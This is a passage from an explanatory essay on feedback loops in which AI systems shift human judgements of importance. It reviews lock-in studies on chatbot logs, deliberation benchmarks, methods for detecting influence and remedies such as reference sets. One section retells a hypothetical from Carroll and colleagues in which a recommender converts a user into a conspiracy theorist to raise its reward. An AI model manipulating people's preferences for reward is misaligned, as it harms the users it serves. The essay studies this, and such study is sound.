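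A language model then listed the concepts that the user or the chatbot mentioned or implied in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total. The researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups nearer the root. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, they looked at pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest group in the tree that contained both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *g* the number in that group, diversity is

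D = 1 − log(average of T/g) / log T

In a tree of a million concepts, *D* is 1 if the smallest group containing each pair is the whole tree, 0.5 if that group always has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Repetition lowers *D* sharply. If 1% of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, the average of *T*/*g* is about 10,000 and *D* falls from 1 to 0.33. One concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions would produce that many identical pairs, so a few users who keep returning to one subject could noticeably change the result.

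### What happened when the model changed

The website switched to newer versions of the models during the year. Qiu and colleagues treated these switches as a natural experiment, a change that researchers don't control but can analyse somewhat like an experiment. They reasoned that each new version had learned from more recent human data, including the views of people influenced by earlier versions. If the loop was reducing diversity, the trend should turn downwards at each switch, while other influences, such as the seasons, would change gradually.

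The method, a regression kink design, compares the slope of the trend just before a date with the slope just after it. A downward bend means only that diversity began to fall faster or rise more slowly, although the paper's abstract reports "sudden but sustained drops in diversity".

Three switches had enough data, and the slope on the main measure turned significantly downwards at all three. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, the slope turned significantly downwards on all six measures the researchers tried. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 were mixed.

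The researchers also followed between 181 and 272 of the heaviest users, depending on the measure, to check that the change was not due to different people using the site. They controlled for user identity, language, message length and other factors. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if the update had made no difference.

| Measure of diversity | Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Same users, effect of each update |
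|---|---|---|
| Tree measure, value-related concepts (main) | down, p < .05 | down, p = .07 |
| Tree measure, all conversations and concepts | down, p < .05 | down, p = .50 |
| Tree measure, automated messages removed | down, p = .15 | down, p = .35 |
| Alternative tree measure, based on depth | down, p = .41 | down, p = .98 |
| How evenly concepts are spread across topics | up, p = .06 | down, p = .04 |
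| How little two conversations overlap in topic | down, p = .63 | down, p = .03 |

All six estimates in the last column point downwards, but only two are statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues consider those two measures secondary because neither accounts for how closely topics are related. Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for six tests, although that correction is strict when the measures overlap as much as these do.

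The study's main results give the direction of each change and its *p*-value, but not its size. In the analysis of heavy users, which does report sizes, each update was associated with a fall of 0.106 in how evenly a user's concepts were spread across topics. That is about a seventh of the typical variation that remained after applying the controls, so the effect would be hard to notice in any one user's chats.

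### Where diversity rose

The researchers also expected diversity to decline over the whole year. Among value-related concepts, diversity fell in chats with GPT-4 but rose in chats with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all conversations and concepts, it fell for both models. But when the researchers removed the suspected automated messages and kept all concepts, diversity rose for GPT-3.5. They suggest that users may have moved specialised tasks from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, but admit that this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-related concepts.

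As people used the site more, diversity tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users, perhaps because new users were still finding things to do with a chatbot and those who found it unhelpful left.

The analysis of heavy users shows another increase in how evenly users' concepts were spread across topics. The measure rose by 0.128 after a gap of about four months in 2023 when GPT-4 was missing from the data, slightly more than the fall associated with one update. Something other than the updates therefore seems to have changed the chats by at least as much.

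### What the updates can show

Besides being trained on more recent human data, a new version of a model may write better code, refuse different requests or give longer answers, and people may then use it for different things. Diversity could fall for any of these reasons even if no user's views had ever reached the training data. The bend in the trend is therefore stronger evidence that a new model changes how people use it than that the return link exists. Outsiders also don't know which recent human data OpenAI used for each version. That data may not include the WildChat conversations, which Qiu and colleagues assume only to resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT.

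Events outside the model may also coincide with an update. New ChatGPT features could draw some people away from the WildChat site, and a war or an election can make many users ask about the same subject. The method handles gradual changes well but not sudden ones. Two of the three versions have 0125 in their names, so if the site adopted both at about the same time, a single event could account for two of the three bends. Researchers could check this by applying the method to many dates without an update and counting how often a similar bend appears.

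The order of the work also makes the result less persuasive. According to the abstract of an earlier workshop version of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, "observations of diversity loss in real-world ChatGPT usage data" prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the later analysis did not test the idea on new data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

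A more basic problem is that falling diversity doesn't distinguish lock-in from learning. In the mathematical model, everyone's beliefs converge on one value both below and above the threshold, and the difference is whether that value is true. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to show that people fail to respond to new evidence, and chat logs alone rarely contain such a test.

### From concepts to importance

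The diversity of the concepts people mention also doesn't measure what they find important. Suppose 60% of political messages are about the economy and 40% about immigration, and a year later the figures are reversed. Users' priorities may have changed, but diversity would be the same. Diversity could also fall without a change in priorities, for example if students used the chatbot for the same essay question.

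The concepts are partly a language model's interpretation. In one example in its instructions, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The example's correct answer lists "conspiracy theory" among the concepts related to the user's messages. Later in a chat, users may also simply be picking up a subject from the chatbot's last answer.

The mathematical model is even harder to apply to importance, because it assumes a true value μ that everyone is trying to find. One substitute for μ would be the average importance people would give an issue without AI, which is *v* in the simple model. A measurement would then be a new experience of the issue, such as a higher grocery bill. Most people would have no measurements of their own for a distant conflict. But people may also disagree about importance because their circumstances or values differ. The model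 treats all such disagreement as measurement error, so if it disappeared and the group settled on the right average, that would count as progress.

### Related models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the WildChat analysis or a detailed reply to it, but several 2026 papers model similar loops. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of information and then learn only from one another and from an AI. The AI's output mixes its previous output with a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Everyone in the model eventually agrees, and the paper measures how far their shared belief is from the unweighted average of what they knew at the start.

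In this model, if the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves on having no AI across all the social networks considered. Above a threshold speed, the AI mostly takes in beliefs it has just influenced, and no such range exists. The harm comes from giving some people's views too much influence, not from runaway confidence. When a majority group listens mainly to itself and also dominates the training data, its views count twice. Giving the minority extra weight helps when the groups are moderately separated but can backfire when they hardly communicate.

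This model may be easier to apply to importance because its baseline is what people thought before the AI influenced them. Researchers could collect those earlier judgements without knowing which were correct, though Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that a true value underlies them.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models how people pass errors on to one another, which Qiu and colleagues leave out, and includes a term for errors that people correct or forget. In its model, each new AI system learns partly from older data and partly from what people currently share. The smaller the proportion of older data, the more strongly errors reinforce themselves.

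Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested double counting in two small language models. They gave the models reports about a yes-or-no question and stated which reports repeated earlier ones. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training for the task had shifted their estimates by about as much as a change from a 50% chance to 73%. Models also trained to ignore repetitions shifted theirs by about as much as a change from 50% to 52% or 53%, and still responded to new evidence. In simulated conversations, where a more confident model led simulated users to repeat its claims more often, training to ignore repetitions reduced the errors by 65% to 91%. But the models were given the origin of every report, and people who repeat a chatbot's view in a message or an article usually don't say where they got it.

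## When a shift is a distortion, and how to detect one

Suppose readers of an AI news service rate the importance of a distant drought at 50 out of 100, and would have rated it at 40 without the service. The service has shifted their judgement by 10 points. To call the shift a distortion, we also need to know what rating they ought to have given. Qiu and colleagues assume a true value in their model of lock-in. For importance, researchers could use as a baseline the judgement people would make without the system, the one they would reach after balanced deliberation, the one they would endorse once they knew about the influence, or one based on measurable consequences. The same 10-point shift can be a distortion under one baseline but not under another.

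### What people would judge without the system

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Under its definition, a system influences a person if it makes any path their preferences could take over time more or less likely than if the system had done nothing.

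Researchers can use this baseline without deciding how much a drought really matters. They only need a comparable group of people without the system, such as the independent listeners in the music market. The baseline is also the *v* of the simple model.

But people without the system still get their views from other sources, such as television news, which the New Haven experiments showed can also change their priorities. So *v* is the rating people would give with some particular alternative to the system, not an opinion free of influence. If newspaper readers would rate the drought at 40 and people who hear the news from friends would rate it at 30, the service has shifted opinion by 10 points or by 20, depending on which alternative we compare it with. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. For a search engine, it could mean an unranked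 list, last year's ranking or no search engine at all.

This baseline also doesn't separate good influences from bad ones. A service that alerts readers to a famine the newspapers have missed can shift their ratings as much as one that exaggerates the importance of a celebrity's divorce. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection to building AI systems around the preferences people would have had anyway, because such systems wouldn't help people improve those preferences.

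### What they would judge after balanced deliberation

To tell those two services apart, we could ask what people would think if they had the time and information to consider the matter properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turns this idea into a test. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and poll them again after they have discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts who disagree.

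If conversations with an AI system move opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as initial evidence that the influence is desirable. People can accept the test without agreeing on which policies are right, as long as they trust the procedure.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half were about chatbots, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. 4,088 Americans rated some of the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated them again. About three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the others talked about travel.

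Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after AI conversations about them (p = .02 for the political proposals and .01 for the proposals about chatbots). Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants rated some as much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

Deliberation also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the AI conversations hardly changed the gap (+0.03). An AI system can therefore match the average opinions that deliberation produces without matching its effect on disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, though they did not test this.

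Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their standard has weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the briefing material and the experts. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An AI system might also fail the test because it gave people better information than the poll did. For these reasons, the researchers do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

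*DeliberationBench* measures support for policies, and applying its method to judgements of importance raises a further problem. Suppose people spend a day discussing climate change and then rate it as more important. They may have learned something, or the organisers may just have put the subject on their minds. A deliberative poll on importance would have to give every issue similar time, and someone would still have to choose which issues to include.

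### What they endorse once they know

We could instead leave the decision to the readers. Researchers would tell them that the service had moved their average rating of the drought from 40 to 50, and ask which number they wanted to keep. This respects people's right to make up their own minds. It also distinguishes readers who are glad to have learned about the drought from those who feel misled.

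However, the service has already changed the person who decides. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob hates the idea of seeing conspiracy content, a reaction scored at −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he scores more of it at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this.

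Asking only Bob's final self for approval is even more permissive, because his earlier objections no longer count. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers comes closest to this rule. Asking only his original self is too restrictive. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one even if he later began to doubt his theories.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that lets the system act only if every version of Bob would be at least as happy with the result as with inaction. This protects him from unwanted conversion. But when the versions disagree as strongly as they do here, the rule prevents the system from acting at all.

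People may also be unable to undo an influence they disapprove of. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports that even warning participants after the writing task did not reduce the attitude shift in the autocomplete experiments.

That result could mean that participants thought about the suggested arguments and agreed with them, or that they could not get back to the opinion they would otherwise have held. To find out which, researchers would have to ask participants directly whether they wanted to keep their new opinion. They could also tell participants what similar people thought without the suggestions, but that information might itself act as an anchor.

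### What the consequences show

Deliberation and endorsement both produce opinions, and everyone could be wrong about what is important. Kahane defends a view that allows for this in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, a philosophical paper about whether humanity matters on a cosmic scale. On his view, something is important in a domain to the extent that it changes the domain's overall value, compared with other things in the domain. The more difference it makes, the more attention it deserves.

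On this view, a slip of the tongue can be important for somebody's career but trivial for the country. Importance also depends on what else is important. Kahane argues that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's influence had been the same. Likewise, a drought can become less important when a war breaks out elsewhere, even if the drought itself hasn't changed.

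If importance is at least partly objective, figures such as deaths, lost homes and lost income provide a partial check, because a feed's influence on its readers can't change losses that have already happened. Suppose a feed ranks a plane crash that killed 200 people above an epidemic that killed 20,000, and the crash has no other consequences that would justify this. On this view, the ranking is wrong even if every reader agrees with it.

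Two people may agree on every figure, though, and still disagree about how to weigh 20,000 deaths against the loss of free elections. The founder of News Minimalist made a similar value judgement when he set the weight for positivity. Many consequences also take years to appear, while a news service has to rank the story today.

### Measuring the shift before judging it

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. In their examples, every rule either encouraged objectionable influence or risked making the system too cautious to be useful. They also point out that changing the story in an example can change our view of it, even if the mathematics stays the same. If the system had converted Bob to regular exercise, many people would praise it for persisting despite his early complaints. Ratings alone therefore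 can't show whether a shift is a distortion or the result of learning.

Researchers can still measure a shift separately from judging it. They can measure it by comparison with people who don't have the system, and a second baseline then helps them judge it. Suppose the service has moved readers' rating of the drought from 40 to 50. If people who have deliberated put it at 55, the service has brought readers closer to a considered view. If they put it at 30, the service has doubled the distance. Researchers should choose the second baseline before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick one that makes the shift look like an improvement.

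### Why growing agreement proves little

A company can't show that its system isn't distorting anything by pointing out that the system's scores agree more closely with its users' ratings every year. As with the press and the voters in Chapel Hill, the system may be following its users, the users may be following the system, or both may be following events. In each row of this invented example, the difference between the system and its users shrinks from 20 points to 2.

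| Explanation | System's score for the drought | Users' average rating | Average rating by people without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI learns from people | 60 → 42 | 40 → 40 | 40 → 40 |
| People follow the AI | 60 → 60 | 40 → 58 | 40 → 40 |
| The drought gets worse | 60 → 80 | 40 → 78 | 40 → 78 |

When more than one of these happens at once, the last column is needed to tell how much of the users' change came from the system.

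*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how much an AI's suggestions can increase people's agreement with it. Schroeder and colleagues asked people to label the themes in 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. When people worked alone, a majority of the five who read each quote confirmed only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, majorities confirmed between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average accuracy score rose from .47 to .79, where 1 is perfect, although its labels had not changed.

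The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community's priorities. When people labelled the quotes without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination, found in only 4 quotes. With text suggestions from GPT-4, people found it in 19, as often as the wish to get back to normal.

A second AI model also would not have been a reliable independent check, because Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (.62) than either model's did with those of people working alone (.44 and .47).

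Growing disagreement doesn't prove that people are independent of the system either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on predictions that affect their own outcomes and describes self-negating feedback loops. For example, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon have to return, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. Similarly, a high AI score for a drought might attract enough aid to relieve it. People would then rate the drought lower than the system had, because they had taken the score seriously.

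### Comparing ways to detect influence

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes in data from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. The main designs for detecting influence differ in how well they separate the two.

| Design | Comparison | What it rules out | What could still mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out group | Users and people randomly denied the system | Outside events, and prior differences between the groups | Contact between the groups, or earlier use of the system |
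| Staggered access | Regions that have the system and regions still waiting | Events that affect all regions equally | Local events, or a launch order that follows public interest |
| Outage or ban | The same users with and without the system | Fixed differences between people, and slow trends | Influence that outlasts the system, or a switch to a rival |
| Planted change | People randomly shown different scores for the same item | Outside events, and the AI following people | A change so large that people notice it, or an effect that builds up slowly |
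| Statistical removal | Recorded ratings and an estimate of uninfluenced ones | Only what its assumptions exclude | Shared tastes that look like influence |

Of the methods in earlier sections, the music market experiment randomly assigned people to parallel worlds, so it rules out other causes better than the cross-lagged model of university rankings or the release-date test on chatbot logs.

A hold-out group is most informative if the company sets it up before launch. If the company recruits it later from people who have used the system for years, the comparison shows only how far their judgements move once they stop using it. A hold-out group can also help to test the return link if the company trains one new system on its users' ratings and another on the hold-out group's, then compares the two systems' scores. In the simple model, the difference would be *a·e*, or just 0.2 points for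 an influence strength of 0.1 and an error of 2 points.

Staggered access lets researchers estimate the system's effect by subtraction. If ratings of the drought rise by 6 points in regions that have just received the system and by 4 points in regions that don't have it yet, the estimated effect is 2 points. The estimate is too high if the company launched first in regions where interest in the drought was already growing faster. The comparison is no longer possible once every region has the system.

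Outages are a weak test of whether an AI system has shifted its users' judgements of importance. If users give the drought the same rating during a two-hour outage as before, the system may never have influenced them, or the influence may have lasted. In the version of the simple model where people start from their previous score, removing the system leaves their scores unchanged. A ban lasts longer, but if a government bans a chatbot during a political crisis, researchers can't easily separate the effect of the ban from that of the crisis.

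### Removing a recommender's influence from old ratings

Sometimes the only evidence is a table of ratings that people gave after using a recommender. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to recover people's true preferences from such a table. They treat the recorded ratings as the sum of true ratings and the recommender's contribution. They call the table of true ratings "a convenient fiction" and admit that separating the two parts requires strong assumptions.

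Their model recommender suggests items similar to those a user has rated highly, learns from the new ratings and repeats the process. This strengthens patterns that many users share, such as a liking for science fiction. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into such patterns and gives each one a strength. Let σ be a pattern's true strength and α a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often users follow recommendations. After suitable scaling, the model implies

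recorded strength = σ/(1 − ασ²)

The formula resembles the amplification factor, except that strong patterns grow much more than weak ones. With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 grows by 1%, one of 0.5 grows by a third, and one of 0.9 becomes more than five times as strong. Sinha and colleagues solve the equation for σ to recover the true strengths, then use these to rebuild the table. They count the rebuilt ratings that differ suspiciously from the recorded ones.

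The method marked 4.9% and 3.9% of ratings as influenced in two datasets from Jester, a joke site without a recommender. It marked 26.6% for Netflix and between 28% and 38% for three datasets from the film site MovieLens. The figures should be lower for a site without a recommender, as they are here, but the datasets also differ in many other ways, such as the number of items and how many of them each person rated.

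The researchers also tested data from Salganik and colleagues' music experiments. The method marked 10.7% of ratings in a "weak" dataset, which they describe as having no download counts, and 15.1% in a "strong" one. But the datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to exactly the 14,341 visitors in the two original experiments. They are therefore probably the first and second experiments, and most visitors in each saw download counts. The higher rate still fits the stronger influence in the second experiment, but 10.7% can't be treated as the rate for people who weren't influenced.

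A bigger problem is that shared tastes can look like influence. Three datasets of beer and wine reviews scored higher than one of food reviews, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that drinkers were responding to common features, such as a wine's age. The same error could occur with news, since most people would rate a war above a yacht race even without a recommender. The method also assumes that the recommender's effects can't dominate people's true preferences, which rules out lock-in from the start. The results can help researchers choose which items to test in an experiment, but they are poor evidence that a recommender changed anyone's mind.

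*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes another statistical approach. It estimates how people would rate an item if the system recommended it to them regardless of their earlier ratings. Random recommendations would avoid the feedback loop more directly, but users would have to put up with them.

### A planted change of 20 points

A planted change gives the most direct estimate of the influence strength *a*. Suppose a news service gives an event a score of 50. Researchers randomly assign participants to see either this score or a false score of 70, and everyone then rates the event's importance from 0 to 100. If the average rating is 44 in the first group and 46 in the second, a change of 20 points in the AI's score has moved people by 2 points, so

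a = 2/20 = 0.1

A difference of 2 points is hard to detect because people disagree so much about importance. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the required number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25²/2² ≈ 2,450

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. They would therefore need about 2,500 people in each group, or 5,000 altogether.

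Even this large experiment gives only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points in either direction, so *a* could be between 0.03 and 0.17. The loop would enlarge a constant error by about 3% at the lower value and 20% at the higher one. The researchers would need four times as many people to halve the margin.

Asking people for a rating both before and after they see the score would save money. If the two ratings had a correlation of .7, about half as many participants would be enough. But people who have just given one number may be reluctant to change it, which would make the system's influence look weaker than it is in ordinary use.

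The company may also object to showing thousands of readers a false score. If it allows a change of only 2 points, the expected effect falls to 0.2 points, and each group needs about 245,000 people. A large platform could recruit that many, but outside researchers would struggle to.

A single test can also miss effects that build up, as the network's influence did in the face experiment. To estimate the effect of daily use, researchers would have to keep the planted difference in place for weeks, making similar changes to new stories as they replaced old ones in the news.

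### Conversations between the groups

The calculation assumes that the two groups don't influence each other. Suppose they talk, and everyone moves a quarter of the way towards the other group's average. (For simplicity, the real score of 50 has no effect here.) The group that saw the higher score drops from 2 points above its uninfluenced level to 1.5, and the other group rises from 0 to 0.5. The difference is now 1 point instead of 2, so the researchers estimate *a* at 0.05, and they would need about 10,000 people per group to detect the effect reliably.

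Talking has halved the measured difference between the groups but not the system's overall effect, since the average across both groups is still 1 point higher than it would have been without the system. If everyone moved halfway towards the other group, the difference would disappear, and the experiment would suggest that the system had no influence.

Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to each condition, because people talk more to their neighbours than to people elsewhere. But people in the same town tend to have similar views, so each extra participant from a town adds less information. If 1% of the variation in ratings is between towns, an experiment with 100 people per town needs about twice as many participants as one that assigns individuals, or roughly 50 towns in each group. National news would still reach every town. King and colleagues' nationwide experiments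 avoided that problem, but each gave only one comparison.

### Fewer people without exposure

Most people still don't use chatbots for news, so researchers can find plenty of non-users, although some of them will see AI summaries in search results. If non-users fell to 5% of the population, researchers would have to contact about 50,000 people to find 2,500 non-users.

The remaining non-users would probably also be unusual. If people who avoid AI rate the drought 5 points lower for unrelated reasons, researchers who simply compare them with users will count those 5 points as part of the system's effect, even if its real effect is only 2. Researchers can adjust for age, education and political views, but not for differences they haven't measured.

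Random assignment solves this problem if enough users agree to give up the system for a while. But the users who give it up may already have adopted some of its priorities, and they will still read articles by journalists who use it. The experiment then measures the effect of direct use during the study and misses any influence that both groups share.

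## Ways to weaken the loop and what each costs

In the simple model, an error grows because people adopt part of it and the next system learns from them. A developer can weaken this loop by changing what people see, so that they adopt less of the error, or by changing what the next system learns from. Neither approach removes the error *e* that each new system adds, and several remedies introduce errors of their own.

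### Showing more than one ranking

Suppose a reader would rate a distant drought at 40 on her own, and a news service scores it at 60. At an influence strength of 0.3, she ends up at 46. If the service also shows a second system's score of 30 and she moves 30% of the way towards the average of the two, she ends up at 41.5. The second score helps here because the two systems err in opposite directions. If the second score were 56, she would end up at 45.4, and the agreement between the systems might make her more confident.

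AI systems often agree with one another, as the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' citation experiment did. A service could instead show how much people disagree, for example that half of a panel rated the drought between 25 and 60. But the middle of the range could become an anchor, and a homepage would still have to put one story at the top. Nobody seems to have tested whether a range shifts judgements of importance less than a single score does.

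Describing a score as uncertain may also help, although warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. If readers treated the service like the poor advisers in Bailey and colleagues' data rather than the good ones, the amplification factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. However, few companies want to present their product as a poor adviser, and readers would also take less notice of the score when it was right.

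### Asking before showing

A developer can ask people for their own rating before showing them the system's, and train only on that first answer. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people agreed with GPT-4 far less often when they couldn't see its suggestions. They also worked no more slowly than people who could, so hiding suggestions would have little drawback for a developer on a similar task. The drawbacks would be greater on a news site, because readers come for the ranking and those willing to rate stories before seeing it may be unusual.

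The first answer avoids the anchor but still reflects some of what the person has learned from the system. In the face experiment, for example, participants applied the network's bias to new faces before seeing its answers for those faces. Similarly, someone who has used a news service for a year may rate the importance of a new drought much as the service would.

### Correcting for who saw what

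People can rate only the stories they see, and a recommender largely decides which ones those are. Suppose 100 readers who follow farming would rate the importance of a story about a drought at 70, and 100 other readers would rate it at 30, for an average of 50. The recommender shows the story to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, so the ratings it collects average 62. If it has recorded how likely each reader was to see the story, it can bring the average back to 50 by counting each rating from the first group 1.25 times and each rating from the second group five times.

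Krauth, Wang and Jordan developed a version of this method, known as inverse probability weighting, in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. Their version also works when a recommender never shows anyone the same item twice. They tested it with 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, and measured how well the system predicted ratings of randomly chosen items. The mean squared error was 2.001 without a correction, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with theirs, about 9% lower than without a correction.

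The correction made different users' recommendations less alike in one simulated setting but more alike in another. Training on randomly chosen items also made them more alike in that second setting, so the researchers concluded that feedback loops are not always what makes recommendations similar.

The method requires detailed records, and Pedreschi and colleagues found that existing data usually lack them. Every item also needs some chance of reaching every user at some point, as in a partly randomised ranking. If that chance is only 1%, a single rating counts as a hundred, so one eccentric reader can noticeably change the result.

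Weighting doesn't undo the outward link. If the service's score had raised every reader's rating of the drought by 5 points, the weighted average would be 55 instead of 50. The correction would have accounted for the missing readers but kept the shift in everyone's judgement. The researchers say their method can be extended to preferences that change over time, but tracking a change more closely still doesn't show how much of it the system caused.

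### Filtering by origin

A developer can also try to keep machine-written text out of the training data. Suppose half of the text comes from the previous system and half from people whom it influences with a strength of 0.5. The next system then gives the previous one a total weight of 0.75, with 0.5 coming directly from machine text and 0.25 through people. A constant error becomes four times as large. A filter that catches 80% of the machine text lowers this factor to 2.4, and a perfect filter lowers it to 2. Filtering can't lower it further, because the remaining text is sincere writing by people whose views the system has shifted.

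Removing those views too would require origin labels like those Huang and colleagues gave their models, and ordinary writing has no such labels. Filters also make mistakes. People who use AI to correct their grammar, perhaps because they write in a second language, could lose their say in what the next system learns even if their opinions are their own.

### Keeping a reference set

A reference set is a collection of human judgements that a developer gathers without AI influence and keeps. Let *r* be the score it gives a topic. If the next system learns from current ratings with weight *w* and from the reference set with weight 1 − *w*, then

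m′ = w·h + (1 − w)·r + e

Suppose that the reference set is correct, so that *r* = *v*. Since *h* is (1 − *a*)*v* + *a·m*, this becomes

m′ = (1 − wa)v + wa·m + e

and the system's score settles at

m* = v + e/(1 − wa)

With a reference set, the amplification factor becomes 1/(1 − *wa*). At an influence strength of 0.8, giving the reference set half the weight lowers the factor from 5 to about 1.7. At a strength of 0.2, the same set lowers it only from 1.25 to 1.11, so reference sets are most useful where people follow the system closely.

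But people's own view *v* can change after the developer has collected the reference set. If *r* = *v* + *d*, the resting point is

m* = v + [e + (1 − w)d]/(1 − wa)

With *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the system inherits about 0.83*d*, although the reference set has only half the weight, because people adopt part of the outdated score and the next system learns it from them.

Suppose the drought was mild when the developer collected the set, and people rated it at 40. It has since become severe, and people without the system would rate it at 60, so *d* is −20. The table shows the system's error at rest for *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 2.

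| Weight of current ratings *w* | Amplification factor | Error if the reference set is up to date | Error if it is 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reference set) | 5.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | +5.0 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | +3.3 | −13.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | +2.5 | −16.3 |
| 0 (reference set only) | 1.0 | +2.0 | −18.0 |

At a weight of 0.75, an outdated set seems better than none only because the two errors have opposite signs. If the set were 20 points too high, the error would be +17.5. At a weight of 0.5, the system gives the severe drought a score of 46.7. People's own ratings settle at 49.3, almost 11 points lower than they would be without the system, so the frozen reference set has replaced the AI's influence with that of people's earlier values.

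The reference set matters even more if people have no fixed view and start each round from their previous rating. In the simple model, their ratings would rise without limit if there were no reference set, but with one they settle at *r* + *e*/(1 − *w*), which is 4 points above the reference set when *w* is 0.5 and *e* is 2. What people thought before the system arrived no longer affects where their ratings settle, so whoever compiles the reference set largely decides everyone's final priorities.

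### Paying for a panel without exposure

A developer can update the reference set with new judgements, but these have to come from people the system has not influenced. If the developer uses its own users' ratings instead, *r* becomes *h*, and the amplification factor returns to 5.

A separate panel would be expensive. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, each story needs ratings from about 625 people for its average to have a margin of error of 2 points. For 100 stories a week, the developer would need 62,500 ratings, or 3,125 people rating 20 stories each. It could save money by keeping a frozen set for lasting questions and asking the panel only about new ones.

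Panel members also have to do without the system. Fybish and Susnjak discuss the ethical problem using the example of a hospital that denies some patients a treatment its model recommends, in order to collect clean data. Missing an AI ranking of the news is usually much less serious, and a developer can pay volunteers to go without it. But if the system also sends flood warnings, the panel should still get them.

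### Retraining until the system settles

A cheaper idea is to keep retraining on current data until another round no longer changes the system. Perdomo and colleagues call such a system performatively stable. It is the best possible fit to the data that its own use produces. They prove that retraining reaches a stable system under a condition on three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
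- β limits how strongly a change in the data or the parameters affects the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.
- γ is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high γ means that one model fits the data clearly better than its neighbours.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable system, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the simple model with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is the influence strength *a*, so the condition is that *a* is less than 1. At *a* = 0.8, ten rounds cover about nine tenths of the distance.

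Retraining may never settle if the condition doesn't hold. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A news ranking could behave like this if a high score for a drought always attracted enough aid to end it and a low score let it return. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the question to economists in the 1950s, who showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

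Later work has relaxed the conditions for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to low regret, meaning an algorithm's total error stays close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Many ordinary learning algorithms have this property, so more systems may settle than the original theorem suggests.

### Why a stable system need not be a good one

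Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable systems to echo chambers, because the data such a system produces never contradict it. In the simple model, a stable system can be 10 points above people's independent view, and retraining on current ratings will not correct it. Stability can also favour the majority. Fybish and Susnjak report that repeatedly retrained models tend to rely increasingly on the largest group in the data, so minorities become under-represented.

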